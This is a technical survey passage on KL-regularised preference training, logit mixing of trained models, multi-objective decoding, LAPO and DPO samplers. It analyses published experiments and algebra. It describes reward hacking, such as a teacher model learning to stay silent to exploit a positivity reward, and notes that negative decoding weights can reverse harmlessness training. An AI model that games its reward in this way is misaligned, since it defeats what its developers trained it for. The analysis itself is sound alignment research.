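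This evidence is reassuring for those models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Rewards from other sources may behave differently. Trading profits, for instance, are heavy-tailed, and capping them would teach a model to ignore very large gains and losses. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can do harm if it varies much more for mediocre responses than for excellent ones. A very high score then usually belongs to a mediocre response with a large error in its favour.

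An advantage of mixing over a limit on drift is that it can sharply reduce the probability of exploitative responses that are very rare under the reference. Suppose training has raised the total probability of a group of such responses from one in a billion to 1%, multiplying each response's probability by the same factor. Exact mixing reduces the total to 0.2% at λ = 0.9 and to about three in a million at λ = 0.5. This is the veto effect described earlier, and it also suppresses good responses that are rare under the reference.

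### When the reference model is unreliable

The veto is weaker for bad behaviour that the reference model sometimes produces. The KL divergence limits how much more common a behaviour can become, but the limit is loose. With 1 nat of drift, a behaviour that the reference model produces once in a million responses can occur in almost 10% of responses. With 10 nats, a behaviour that it produces once in 22,000 responses can occur in every response.

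Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is dangerous when the reference is only an approximation of people we trust. Suppose these people never do something harmful, but a model that imitates them does it 1% of the time because its training data doesn't rule it out. A policy that also does it 1% of the time can have zero drift from the reference, yet its KL divergence from the people is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the reference is an idealised predictor in a situation it has never seen, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with little drift if the reward and the situation are simple to describe. More training data raises the safe limit on drift extremely slowly.

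They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model that served as the reference and also played a student in a 256-token conversation. A trained model played the teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and training limited its total drift to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the drift came from the first few silences, because after those the reference itself predicted more silence.

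GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's teaching over the 20-nat model's in 89% of comparisons, and over the 10-nat model's in 85%. It chose the 10-nat model's over the 20-nat model's in 82%. Longer conversations with the same limit on total drift did not make silence less frequent, even though the average drift per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting total drift instead of drift per token.

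The experiment doesn't show that every KL limit fails. The reference had no supervised fine-tuning, the reward was crude and none of the limits was below 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues also admit that their theory describes an unrealistically powerful predictor. They still consider KL divergence a better safeguard than total variation distance. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference is perfect.

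The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the trusted people. When the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, low drift from this reference guarantees low drift from the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

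Token-level mixing may offer little protection against a pattern like the teacher's silence. Suppose the reference has a 1% chance of falling silent at each turn, the trained model has a 99% chance, and both stay silent once they have fallen silent. At λ = 0.5, the mixture has a 50% chance of falling silent at the first turn. At λ = 0.25, the chance is only 9% per turn, but the chance of falling silent within ten turns is 61%.

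## What happens when models trained for different rewards are mixed?

A chatbot's developers may want it to be helpful, harmless and entertaining, and users may want different balances of the three. If the developers train a separate model for each objective, they can set the balance by mixing the models' output distributions, without another training run. The mixing weights control both how much each reward counts and how far the result drifts from the reference model.

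### Adding rewards by adding logits

Suppose two models start from the same reference π₀, and training at the same β has made each the best policy for its own reward, r₁ or r₂. The best policy for the combined reward λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp( (λ₁ r₁(y) + λ₂ r₂(y)) / β )

As in the case of one reward, we can replace each exp(rᵢ/β) with πᵢ/π₀, because the normalising constants cancel. This gives

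π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−λ₁−λ₂) × π₁(y)^λ₁ × π₂(y)^λ₂

Liu and colleagues derive the same formula for any number of rewards. The exponent on the reference is 1 minus the sum of the other weights.

If both models have a weight of 0.5, the reference model has a weight of 0, so the program doesn't need to run it. The mixture is the policy that training on the average of the two rewards would produce. If both have a weight of 1, the reference has a weight of −1, so the program adds the two models' logits and subtracts the reference's. The subtraction keeps the reference from counting twice, since both trained models already include it. This mixture is the best policy for the sum of the rewards at β, which is also the best policy for their average at β/2.

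Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 0.7 and responses B, C and D 0.1 each. The first reward is 2 for B, the second is 2 for C, and both are 1.5 for D. All other rewards are zero. The table shows the exact mixtures at β = 1.

| Weights on the two models | A | B | C | D | Average of the two rewards | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (reference) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |
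| 1 and 0 (first model) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 0.72 and 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1.07 | 0.71 |

When the two trained models are mixed with weights of 1 and 1, D is by far the most likely response because it does well on both rewards, even though neither model ranks it first.

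In the row for 0.5 and 0.5, the mixture has a lower average reward than the first model alone, but it drifts only half as far because the two models' preferences for B and C partly cancel. After subtracting the drift penalty, the mixture scores 0.53 and the first model 0.37. Raising both weights to 0.72 brings the mixture to the same drift as the first model, with an average reward of 0.89 instead of 0.76. Comparing a mixture with its components on reward alone can therefore be misleading.

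Rewards can also have unequal influence when the models are mixed with equal weights. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, its reward counts about twice as much. Halving the KL strength β from 0.1 to 0.05 also doubles a model's log-ratios, so the model needs half the weight for its reward to count the same.

### Mixing instead of averaging reward models

Developers who don't fully trust any one reward model can use an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response and training uses the average score. The formula above shows that training one policy on each of K reward models and mixing the policies at weights of 1/K gives the same policy as training once on the average reward. If the reward models' errors are independent and have equal variance, both methods divide the variance of the error by K.

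Suppose a prompt has one good response and two bad ones, X and Y, all equally likely under the reference model. Two reward models both score the good response 1, but the first scores X 1.5 and Y 0, while the second scores X 0 and Y 1.5. At β = 0.25, the policy trained on each reward model produces the good response only 12% of the time, because it puts most of its probability on the bad response that its reward model overrates. Mixing the two policies' logits equally raises this to 58%. Mixing removes errors only to the extent that the reward models make different ones, so if both had scored X 1.5 and Y 0, the mixture would have stayed at 12%.

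Getting this result by mixing takes more compute than training one model on the average reward, because it requires K training runs instead of one, and K models must run for every token. But developers can reduce the weight of a reward model that turns out to be poor, or add another one, without repeating the earlier runs. Mixing may also average out some random differences between training runs, which a single run can't do.

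An ensemble can also use the lowest score instead of the average. In the example, this would give the good response a score of 1 and both bad ones 0, and training would produce the good response 96% of the time. In general, mixing can't reproduce this rule, because the lowest score is not a weighted sum of the scores. Nor can we work out the lowest score from the policies, because they determine each reward only up to an unknown constant for each prompt, so we can't tell which of two reward models scored a response lower. A drawback of using the lowest score is that a good response gets a low score whenever one reward model underrates it.

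*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) protects the objective that does worst on average, rather than the lowest score for each response, and needs no weights from the user. It sets up a game in which the policy tries to raise the weighted total reward while an opponent chooses the weights that make it lowest. Solving the game as a convex optimisation problem improved worst-case results compared with baselines, including equal weighting.

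With a KL penalty, the solution of such a game is a geometric mixture. For any fixed weights on the rewards, the best policy is a mixture, and its penalised score is β log Z, where Z is the normalising constant for the weighted reward. The opponent chooses the weights that minimise this score. In the example with four responses, those weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which give a score of 0.53, compared with 0.69 when only one reward counts.

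### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues turned the identity for several rewards into a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every model scores the possible next tokens, and the program chooses

the token t with the highest value of w₁ z₁(t) + w₂ z₂(t) + …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on sum to 1, so the reference drops out. MOD therefore uses the same mixed logits as ordinary logit mixing, but it always takes the top token instead of sampling. The weights can also be negative, which can reverse the objective that a model was trained for, including harmlessness.

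To justify choosing a single response, Shi and colleagues restate the goal as finding the response with the highest probability under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. The most likely response under the exact mixture, y*, solves this problem when the threshold equals the reward of y*. It maximizes log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, where π₀ is the reference model and r is the weighted reward, so no response with at least as much reward can have a higher reference probability.

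However, choosing one token at a time can miss y*. Suppose the mixture starts with A 40% of the time and B 60%. Only one continuation can follow A, while two equally likely continuations can follow B. The complete response starting with A then has a probability of 40%, and each of the two starting with B has 30%. The greedy rule chooses B, even though the most likely complete response starts with A.

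MOD saves the most training when people want many different balances between objectives. Three objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 give 66 possible weightings. Retraining would need a run for each, while MOD needs only the three single-objective models. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, each reinforcement learning run took 18 hours on three GPU workers. However, MOD has to run every model with a nonzero weight during generation.

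### How MOD compares with retraining

To test MOD on summaries of Reddit posts, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write summaries and used it as the reference model. They then trained one model for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post, using PPO and existing reward models. The retraining baseline used PPO on the weighted sum of the two rewards. Across eleven weightings, MOD generally achieved better combinations of quality and faithfulness than the retrained models.

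The theory doesn't predict this advantage. If every model had reached its optimum and mixing were exact, MOD and retraining would produce the same distribution. The difference must come from imperfect training, decoding one token at a time, or both. For instance, the single-objective models may have drifted further than the retrained ones, or mixing may have averaged out some of their errors.

The second test used three Llama 2 7B assistants, one trained to be helpful, one to be harmless and one to be humorous. When Shi and colleagues mixed two at a time, MOD did worse than retraining at balancing harmlessness and humour. In a separate test on safety, they used DPO and an Alpaca 7B reference, with one set of comparisons for better answers and another for safer ones. MOD did slightly worse than a retraining method that applies DPO to several objectives. Where MOD doesn't beat retraining, it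 does only modestly worse.

The mixture of all three assistant models compared less favourably with the single models. The table gives average rewards over 2,000 prompts, and its last column is the average of the three rewards.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
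| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The humour model has a much higher average than MOD, and the harmlessness model has a slightly higher one. Choosing one of the three models at random for each prompt would give an average of 0.41, almost as high as MOD's. Shi and colleagues report a 12.8% improvement for equal weights, but the baseline is averaging the models' parameters, not the best single model.

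The same pattern holds at other weights. In all ten tested weightings that counted all three objectives, one of the single models had a higher weighted score than MOD. MOD can still suit a user who won't accept a very low score on any objective. The humour model, for example, has a high average but a slightly negative helpfulness score.

The example with four responses suggests why this might happen. When rewards conflict, a mixture whose weights sum to 1 stays closer to the reference than its components do, so it can get less reward and still be the best policy after the KL penalty. If the theory held exactly here, the humour model would have to be at least 0.22/β nats further from the reference than the equal mixture. A mixture whose weights sum to more than 1 might then beat the humour model at the same drift.

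We can't check this because Shi and colleagues report reward but don't measure drift. They say that MOD gives no distribution to sample from, so they can't measure its KL divergence directly as earlier studies did. Instead, they show example responses as evidence that MOD does not move far from the reference.

Greedy decoding puts all its probability on one response, so its KL divergence from the reference is minus the log of the reference's probability for that response. This number mostly reflects the lack of randomness. If the reference gives its top token a probability of 0.5 at every step, greedy decoding from the reference alone would have a divergence of 69 nats after 100 tokens. Sampling from the mixed logits, as DeRa does, would give a more useful measurement.

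Shi and colleagues scored the assistant models with the same kind of automatic reward models that guided their training, so some of any improvement could be over-optimisation. The experiments show that MOD can move between measured objectives, but they don't show whether it gives more reward than retraining at equal drift.

### Combining the TÜLU models

Shi and colleagues also combined three existing models from the TÜLU 2 family. CodeTÜLU-2-7B was trained to write code with SFT alone. The other two were trained on comparisons with DPO, TÜLU-2-HH-13B for safety and TÜLU-2-Ultra-13B for general quality. The table shows scores for reasoning (BBH), grade-school mathematics (GSM), toxic output (Toxigen, where lower is better) and coding (Codex). The weights are in the order code, safety and general quality.

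| Test | Code model alone | Safety model alone | General model alone | Weights 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | Weights 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | Weights 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 41.68 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 21.95 | 35.37 | 45.12 |
| GSM | 33.0 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| BBH | 49.1 | 48.3 | 49.4 | 55.74 | 55.0 | 52.96 |
| Toxigen | 5.0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

A mixture's score doesn't have to lie between those of its components. At equal weights, the reasoning score was more than six points above that of the best single model, while the coding score fell to 21.95, below those of all three. Coding may have suffered because a program can be written correctly in many ways. If the models favour different ones, a token acceptable to all of them may belong to none of their solutions. The published scores don't test this explanation.

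With three-quarters of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.12 on coding, while the coding model alone scored 41.68. If the test used the usual set of 164 programming problems, as the mixtures' scores suggest, the gain is about six problems. Shi and colleagues report that this mixture improved on CodeTÜLU by 7.9% to 33.3% in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but its mathematics score of 44.0 was below those of both 13-billion-parameter models. The researchers tried only three weightings and say they did not choose them carefully, so better ones may exist.

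### When the models have different references

The TÜLU models don't fit the identity exactly, because models of 7 and 13 billion parameters cannot share a reference. We can still work out what their mixture optimises. If each model i is the best policy for a reward rᵢ at strength βᵢ, starting from its own reference qᵢ, then a mixture of two such models is

π(y) ∝ q₁(y)^w₁ × q₂(y)^w₂ × exp( w₁ r₁(y)/β₁ + w₂ r₂(y)/β₂ )

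The weights therefore mix the reference models as well as the rewards. Some of the TÜLU mixtures' reasoning gains may come from combining the original models' knowledge rather than the effects of training for different objectives.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers the corresponding training problem, in which one policy is trained with a weighted sum of penalties for drifting from several references. It proves that the exact solution is the same as if the references' geometric mixture were the only reference. As in the earlier account of geometric mixtures, the proof uses the fact that the weighted sum of KL divergences from the references equals the KL divergence from their geometric mixture plus a constant that is the same for every policy.

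Earlier work by Le and colleagues used an approximation that leads to a weighted harmonic mean instead. Suppose two equally weighted references give three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The harmonic mean gives the middle token 0.47, while the exact solution, the geometric mixture, gives it 0.38. The approximation therefore gives a higher probability to the token on which the references agree.

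If training penalises the divergence from each reference to the policy, instead of the usual divergence from the policy to each reference, the effective reference becomes the arithmetic mixture. A single reference can then no longer rule out a response by giving it a very low probability. Developers would therefore keep the usual penalty if they want each reference to be able to rule out responses, and reverse it if they want a wider range of responses.

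Training with several penalties also avoids the token-level error of logit mixing. The program can sample complete responses from the policy being trained, compute their log-probabilities under each reference and average the resulting penalties. It doesn't need to sample from the geometric mixture or compute its normalising constant. However, the algorithm in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also uses that mixture to generate the pairs of responses that people compare, which would require logit mixing or a more exact sampler.

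The paper also studies how quickly errors shrink as the number of comparisons, n, grows. With the usual direction of the KL penalty, the loss in penalised reward falls in proportion to 1/n. With the opposite direction, the paper proves only a rate of 1/√n. These rates are a poor guide to how much data a real system needs, because the bound for the usual direction also grows with the exponential of four times the largest possible reward. For a maximum reward of 5, that factor is nearly 500 million.

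### Alternatives to mixing trained models

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) contrasts MOD with training a single model that takes the desired weights as an input. Such a model is usually trained for high average reward over many weightings. Only one model has to run, but it must learn to respond to weightings that were rare or absent in training.

Other methods adjust a base model's predictions during generation. *Merge and Guide* (2025), which describes MOD as the closest earlier work, adjusts the logits with value models, which predict the reward a partial response will lead to. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) scores every token with a separate reward model for each objective, and the user sets the objectives' relative importance. Both need additional models to score text, whereas MOD gets its reward information from the trained policies.

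*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) questions whether developers should reduce several rewards to a weighted sum. It keeps the rewards separate and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for good combinations of small trained additions to a shared model. In theory, a weighted sum doesn't exclude any of the best trade-offs. Choosing between two policies at random can give any weighted average of their expected rewards, so the attainable combinations form a convex set, and every best trade-off maximises some weighted sum. But real networks may not be able to represent all these policies, and users may not know which weights lead to the trade-off they want.

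*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) switches between models at each token instead of combining their predictions. The method requires a target reward to be available during generation. Each model proposes ten candidates for the next token, and for each candidate the program estimates the target reward that would follow if that model wrote the rest of the response. It subtracts a penalty for the model's drift from the reference at that step, then picks the token with the highest result across all models. With two models, the program evaluates 20 candidates for every token, which takes much more computation than adding two sets of logits.

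Switching can help when different models are good at different parts of a response. In a published example, two models each answer −10 when asked for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30, but switching between them gives the correct answer, 0. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that switching between models with different strengths worked better than switching between two similar models.

The Collab paper tested its method in seven settings, using conversations and questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10. Collab won or tied in 55% to 72% of comparisons with decoding from a single model, and in 50% to 74% of comparisons with best-of-n sampling. Counting ties makes these figures higher than ordinary win rates. If 20% of comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each win or tie 60% of the time.

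Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the method falls short of the best policy for the target reward. The bound depends on how closely that reward matches the reward of the most suitable single model, so it doesn't show that combining models helps. The experiments suggest that the method improves on single models, but they don't compare it with a fixed-weight logit mixture, so they don't show whether choosing a model at every token is worth the extra computation over adding the logits.

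## What happens when logits are mixed during training?

DeRa and MOD mix the logits of models that are already trained, but other methods mix logits during training. One approach trains the mixture itself as the policy, so generating text afterwards still requires both models. The other uses the mixture only to produce responses that a single model learns from, and that model then generates text on its own.

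### Training one part of a mixture

Gan and Zhu train a mixture of two versions of one model with a method called Logit-Averaged Policy Optimization (LAPO). The frozen version has been through SFT and serves as the reference. The trainable version starts as the ordinary instruction-tuned model, without that SFT. They sample each token from the logit mixture, with weight λ on the trainable version (λ = 0.5 in the main experiments). A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. An automatic check, rather than human feedback, determines the reward.

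The updates follow Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for such rewards. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem (eight here) and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. Ordinary GRPO applies these changes to the probabilities of the model in training, usually with a KL penalty. LAPO applies them to the mixture's probabilities, without a KL penalty, and adjusts only the trainable model's parameters.

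If all eight responses fail, their rewards all equal the group average and the model learns nothing from them. On cn_k12, a set of school mathematics problems, the trainable model, an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, never used the required format before training, so on its own every group would have failed. Mixed equally with the SFT model, it solved 55.6% of 500 problems. If every problem had that chance of success at each attempt, only about one group in 660 would fail completely. Problems vary in difficulty, so more groups than that fail in practice, but the mixture clearly produces groups the model can learn from. On the MATH benchmark, Gan and Zhu found that LAPO reached about the same accuracy with groups of four as with groups of eight, using half as many generated responses.

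### What the mixture gained

Gan and Zhu tested LAPO with Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, cn_k12 and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Fixed-weight LAPO beat GRPO with a KL penalty on all three tests at all three model sizes, by 7–15% on MATH and 2–5% on the other two.

They also ran the two components separately on 200 held-out problems per combination. The table gives percentages, and an answer counts as correct only if its format is also right.

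| Test and size | Correct, SFT | Correct, trained | Correct, mixture | Format, SFT | Format, trained | Format, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5B | 39.5 | 53.0 | 67.5 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| MATH, 3B | 59.0 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 95.0 | 90.5 | 91.5 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| MMLU, 1.5B | 40.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 100 |
| MMLU, 3B | 48.0 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
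| MMLU, 7B | 64.0 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 100 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| cn_k12, 1.5B | 27.5 | 21.0 | 43.0 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 70.5 |
| cn_k12, 3B | 37.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| cn_k12, 7B | 58.5 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 84.0 | 92.5 | 87.0 |

The mixture's largest gains come from formatting. On MATH at 1.5B, its accuracy is 14.5 points higher than that of the trained model alone, but it also gets the format right 29 points more often. Among correctly formatted answers, the trained model is right 84% of the time and the mixture 73%. One problem asks for the radius of the circle x² + 8x + y² − 6y = 0. The SFT model makes an arithmetic mistake and puts the wrong answer, 6, in the required box. The trained model works out the right answer, 5, but never writes a box. The mixture gives the correct derivation and boxes the 5. As in Stahlberg and colleagues' translation experiments, training does little to teach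 the trainable model what the frozen model already supplies, in this case the boxed format.

When the trained model can already handle the format, mixing in the reference may only lower accuracy. On MMLU, the trained model alone beats the mixture at all three sizes, by 1.5, 5 and 3 points. Across all nine combinations, the mixture averages 62.8% and the trained model 59.6%, but without the two mathematics results at 1.5B, the trained model leads by 66.0% to 64.9%. Each test has 200 problems, so gaps of a few points could be chance. Still, those who train with LAPO have reason to test the trained model alone before running both.

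### Averaging logits or probabilities

Gan and Zhu compared the geometric and arithmetic mixtures on the 500 problems from cn_k12. They mixed the SFT model with the 1.5B instruction-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't cover training a mixture.

| Weight on the SFT model | Correct, geometric | Correct, arithmetic | Format, geometric | Format, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
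| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 17.6% | 0.6% | 32.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 50.4% | 3.0% | 80.2% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 55.6% | 47.2% | 89.2% | 75.0% |
| 0.6 | 47.6% | 50.6% | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.7 | 45.4% | 46.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% |
| 0.8 | 45.4% | 44.0% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 39.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

The geometric mixture has the higher peak, at 55.6% compared with 50.6% for the arithmetic mixture. A five-point gap on 500 problems is suggestive but not conclusive, especially because both peaks come from a search over weights on those same problems. At weights of 0.6 and 0.7, the arithmetic mixture does slightly better.

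The difference below 0.5 is much clearer, probably because the geometric mixture lets an extremely confident model determine the token with well under half the weight. Suppose the instruction-tuned model gives the correct formatting token a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.99, while the SFT model gives the correct token 0.9999. If the program always takes the most likely token, as in Gan and Zhu's main evaluations, the arithmetic mixture picks the correct one only when the SFT model's weight is above 0.495. The geometric mixture picks it from a weight of 0.333, because going from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles the log-odds but hardly changes the probability.

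The choice of mixture seems to matter most at the start of training. When Gan and Zhu trained both kinds on MATH with the 3B model, the geometric mixture started about 11 points ahead, then stayed 2–5 points ahead for the rest of the 40 steps.

### The trainable model can cancel the reference

Gan and Zhu describe logit averaging as an implicit regulariser and hypothesise that it acts as an implicit trust region, a limit on how far a policy may move. They report no measurement of KL divergence from the reference, and the algebra gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

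Suppose some policy with logits z* earns the highest reward. If z₀ stands for the reference's logits, the mixture equals that policy when the trainable model's logits, z_θ, are

z_θ(t) = ( z*(t) − (1 − λ) z₀(t) ) / λ

For any fixed λ above zero, these are finite numbers as long as both policies give every token some probability. A sufficiently flexible trainable model can therefore cancel the reference completely, and the mixture can reach every policy that a single model could, however far that policy is from the reference.

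For example, suppose the reference gives token A 99 times the probability of token B, but B earns more reward. At λ = 0.5, the mixture gives B 99 times the probability of A if the trainable model's odds for B over A are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The mixture has then drifted 4.5 nats from the reference at this token. The soft veto described earlier holds only while the other model's logits are fixed, and training changes them.

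A KL penalty, by contrast, applies to the drift of the final distribution, whatever logits produce it. Under the penalised objective given earlier, the best policy's gain in reward must be at least β times its drift. With rewards between 0 and 1, its drift is therefore at most 1/β nats. At β = 0.01, the value in Gan and Zhu's baseline, that limit is 100 nats, so the penalty there was not a tight limit either. A larger β would tighten it, whereas no fixed λ above zero gives any limit.

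What mixing does change is the path of training. When the mixture produces token a, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to the trainable logit of token t is

λ × ( 1 − g(t) ) if t = a, and −λ × g(t) otherwise

where g is the mixture's distribution. This is the usual gradient multiplied by λ. The mixture then feels only a fraction λ of the resulting change in the trainable logits, so a plain gradient step moves the mixed logits by λ² times the usual amount. If every token had its own adjustable logit, LAPO at λ = 0.5 would be the same as training a single policy without a penalty, starting from the mixture and using a quarter of the learning rate. In a real network, tokens share parameters and common optimisers rescale the gradients, so the correspondence is looser. Slower movement from a better starting point can still help a short training run, and it may keep drift low for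 a while.

The formula for the cancelling logits also explains why the trained model can behave oddly on its own. At λ = 0.5, its logits are 2z* − z₀, which are twice as far from the reference logits as the mixture's are, in the same direction. This overshoot may be part of the reason the 1.5B model so often omits the required format.

### Adjusting the weight as training proceeds

Gan and Zhu also tried changing the weight during training. After each step, the trainable model and the mixture both answer 100 validation problems. Let s be the number that only the mixture solves minus the number that only the trainable model solves. The new weight on the reference is

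1 − λ = 1 / (1 + exp( −(s − 25)/35 ))

If the mixture solves 25 more problems than the trainable model alone, the trainable model and the reference get equal weight. If it solves no more, the reference still gets a weight of 0.33, so it has considerable influence even when it brings no benefit. The extra answers add about 10% to the computation needed to generate responses.

On MATH, the adaptive weight gave about the same accuracy as a fixed weight of 0.5, and on MMLU with the 3B model it ended very slightly ahead. Gan and Zhu suggest that the trainable model may dominate the mixture after enough updates, which would make the exact weight unimportant. We would expect this if training can compensate for the reference.

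They also describe a possible failure. If the trainable logits grow very large, they outweigh the reference logits at any ordinary weight. The mixture and the trainable model then give the same answers, so s is zero even if the reference alone would do better. To fix this, they also test the reference alone. If s − 25 is close to zero and the reference beats the trainable model, the program gives the reference all the weight.

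As published, this condition would miss the failure. Identical answers make s − 25 equal to −25, not zero, so the override would not take effect with the recommended offset of 25. Even with the condition corrected, the trainable model receives no gradient while the reference has all the weight, so its logits don't shrink and can dominate again as soon as the program gives it some weight. Because the check responds to lower accuracy, a policy whose answers remained correct could also drift a long way without triggering it. Limiting drift would require a penalty on the mixture itself or a bound on the trainable logits.

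### How much the training contributed

LAPO's advantage over GRPO reflects several differences between the two setups, including their starting points. The GRPO baseline starts from the SFT model, while LAPO starts from an equal mixture of the SFT and instruction-tuned models. On cn_k12 at 1.5B, these starting points score 39.8% and 55.6%, so LAPO begins almost 16 points ahead.

In that case, the head start could account for the whole gain over the SFT model. The mixture beat the SFT model by 15.5 points on the 200 problems after LAPO training, and by 15.8 points on the 500 problems before any reinforcement learning. The SFT model scored 27.5% on the first test and 39.8% on the second, so the problems or the model versions probably differ, and we can't compare the totals directly. Training may have contributed much more on MATH, but the published results there don't include a 1.5B mixture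 before training.

Gan and Zhu also tried only one KL strength, 0.01, in the penalised baseline. This choice can matter a lot, since doubling β more than doubled Zephyr's arithmetic score in Liu and colleagues' results. LAPO did beat unpenalised GRPO on MATH with the 3B model, but that GRPO run also started from the SFT model. Gan and Zhu conclude that GRPO loses what the model learned in SFT, while LAPO keeps it in the mixture. This is plausible, but the different starting points could also explain the result.

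Another experiment suggests that the starting point matters. When the instruction-tuned model replaced the SFT reference on cn_k12, LAPO started much lower and never quite caught up. A more direct test would be to train the instruction-tuned model alone, mix it with the SFT model afterwards and compare the result with LAPO. This might fail for the smallest model, whose responses would earn no reward at first, but it could work for larger ones. Without this test, we don't know how much of LAPO's result is due to mixing during training and how much to having two models at the end.

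### Sampling better pairs for DPO

When a mixture is used only to generate training responses, the reference can influence what a model learns without being part of the finished system. One use is in online DPO, where a model repeatedly generates pairs of responses, a judge compares them and DPO updates the model. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studied which pairs help the model learn fastest.

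DPO's implicit reward should match the true reward, up to a constant. For two responses, let x be the true reward gap and x̂ the gap in implicit reward. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers the first response with probability σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The DPO gradient for the pair is proportional to σ(x) − σ(x̂). The same error in the gap produces a smaller difference when the responses are far apart in quality, because σ is flatter away from zero. If the true gap is 0.1 and the implicit gap is 0, the difference is 0.025. If the true gap is 1 and the implicit gap is 0.9, the error is still 0.1 but the difference is only 0.020.

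Sampling can compensate by choosing pairs in proportion to the inverse of σ's slope, which is

2 + exp(x) + exp(−x)

The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses uniformly. The other terms correspond to drawing one response with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r), where r is the reward. With a suitable learning rate, every pair's error then cancels to first order, leaving only terms in the square of the error. The true reward is unknown, so Shi and colleagues replace it with the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), which requires only the current policy π and the reference π₀.

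The largest error after T updates is provably at most 0.588^T with uniform sampling (linear convergence) and at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the sampler based on the implicit reward (quadratic convergence). After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 and 2 × 10^−7. An example with three responses shows that uniform sampling can be limited to the linear rate.

The theorem assumes a separate parameter for every response, rewards between 0 and 1, and an exact gradient computed over all possible pairs. None of this holds for a language model. If the gradient is noisy, the guarantee weakens to an error of about 14 times the noise scale, reached after a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of one over that scale. That result also requires very small noise and, for the sampler based on the implicit reward, an extra step that rejects some pairs. Shi and colleagues haven't proved that uniform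 sampling is slower when the gradient is noisy, because they have no matching lower bound for that case.

Uniform sampling makes no sense for text either, because almost every possible string is gibberish. The practical version therefore concentrates on responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Some pairs come entirely from the current policy. In the others, the two responses come from

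π(y)^(3/2) × π₀(y)^(−1/2) and π(y)^(1/2) × π₀(y)^(1/2)

after rescaling. These are geometric mixtures with λ = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, so one response comes from beyond the current policy and the other from halfway back to the reference. A program generates both by mixing logits. Token-level mixing gives only an approximation, but here it affects which pairs the model learns from, not the policy that people eventually use.

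Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of training on two sets of prompts, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt. An existing reward model labelled the pairs. The table shows how often each method's final responses beat the reference model's on test prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | both from the reference | 73.3% | 79.0% |
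| On-policy DPO | both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
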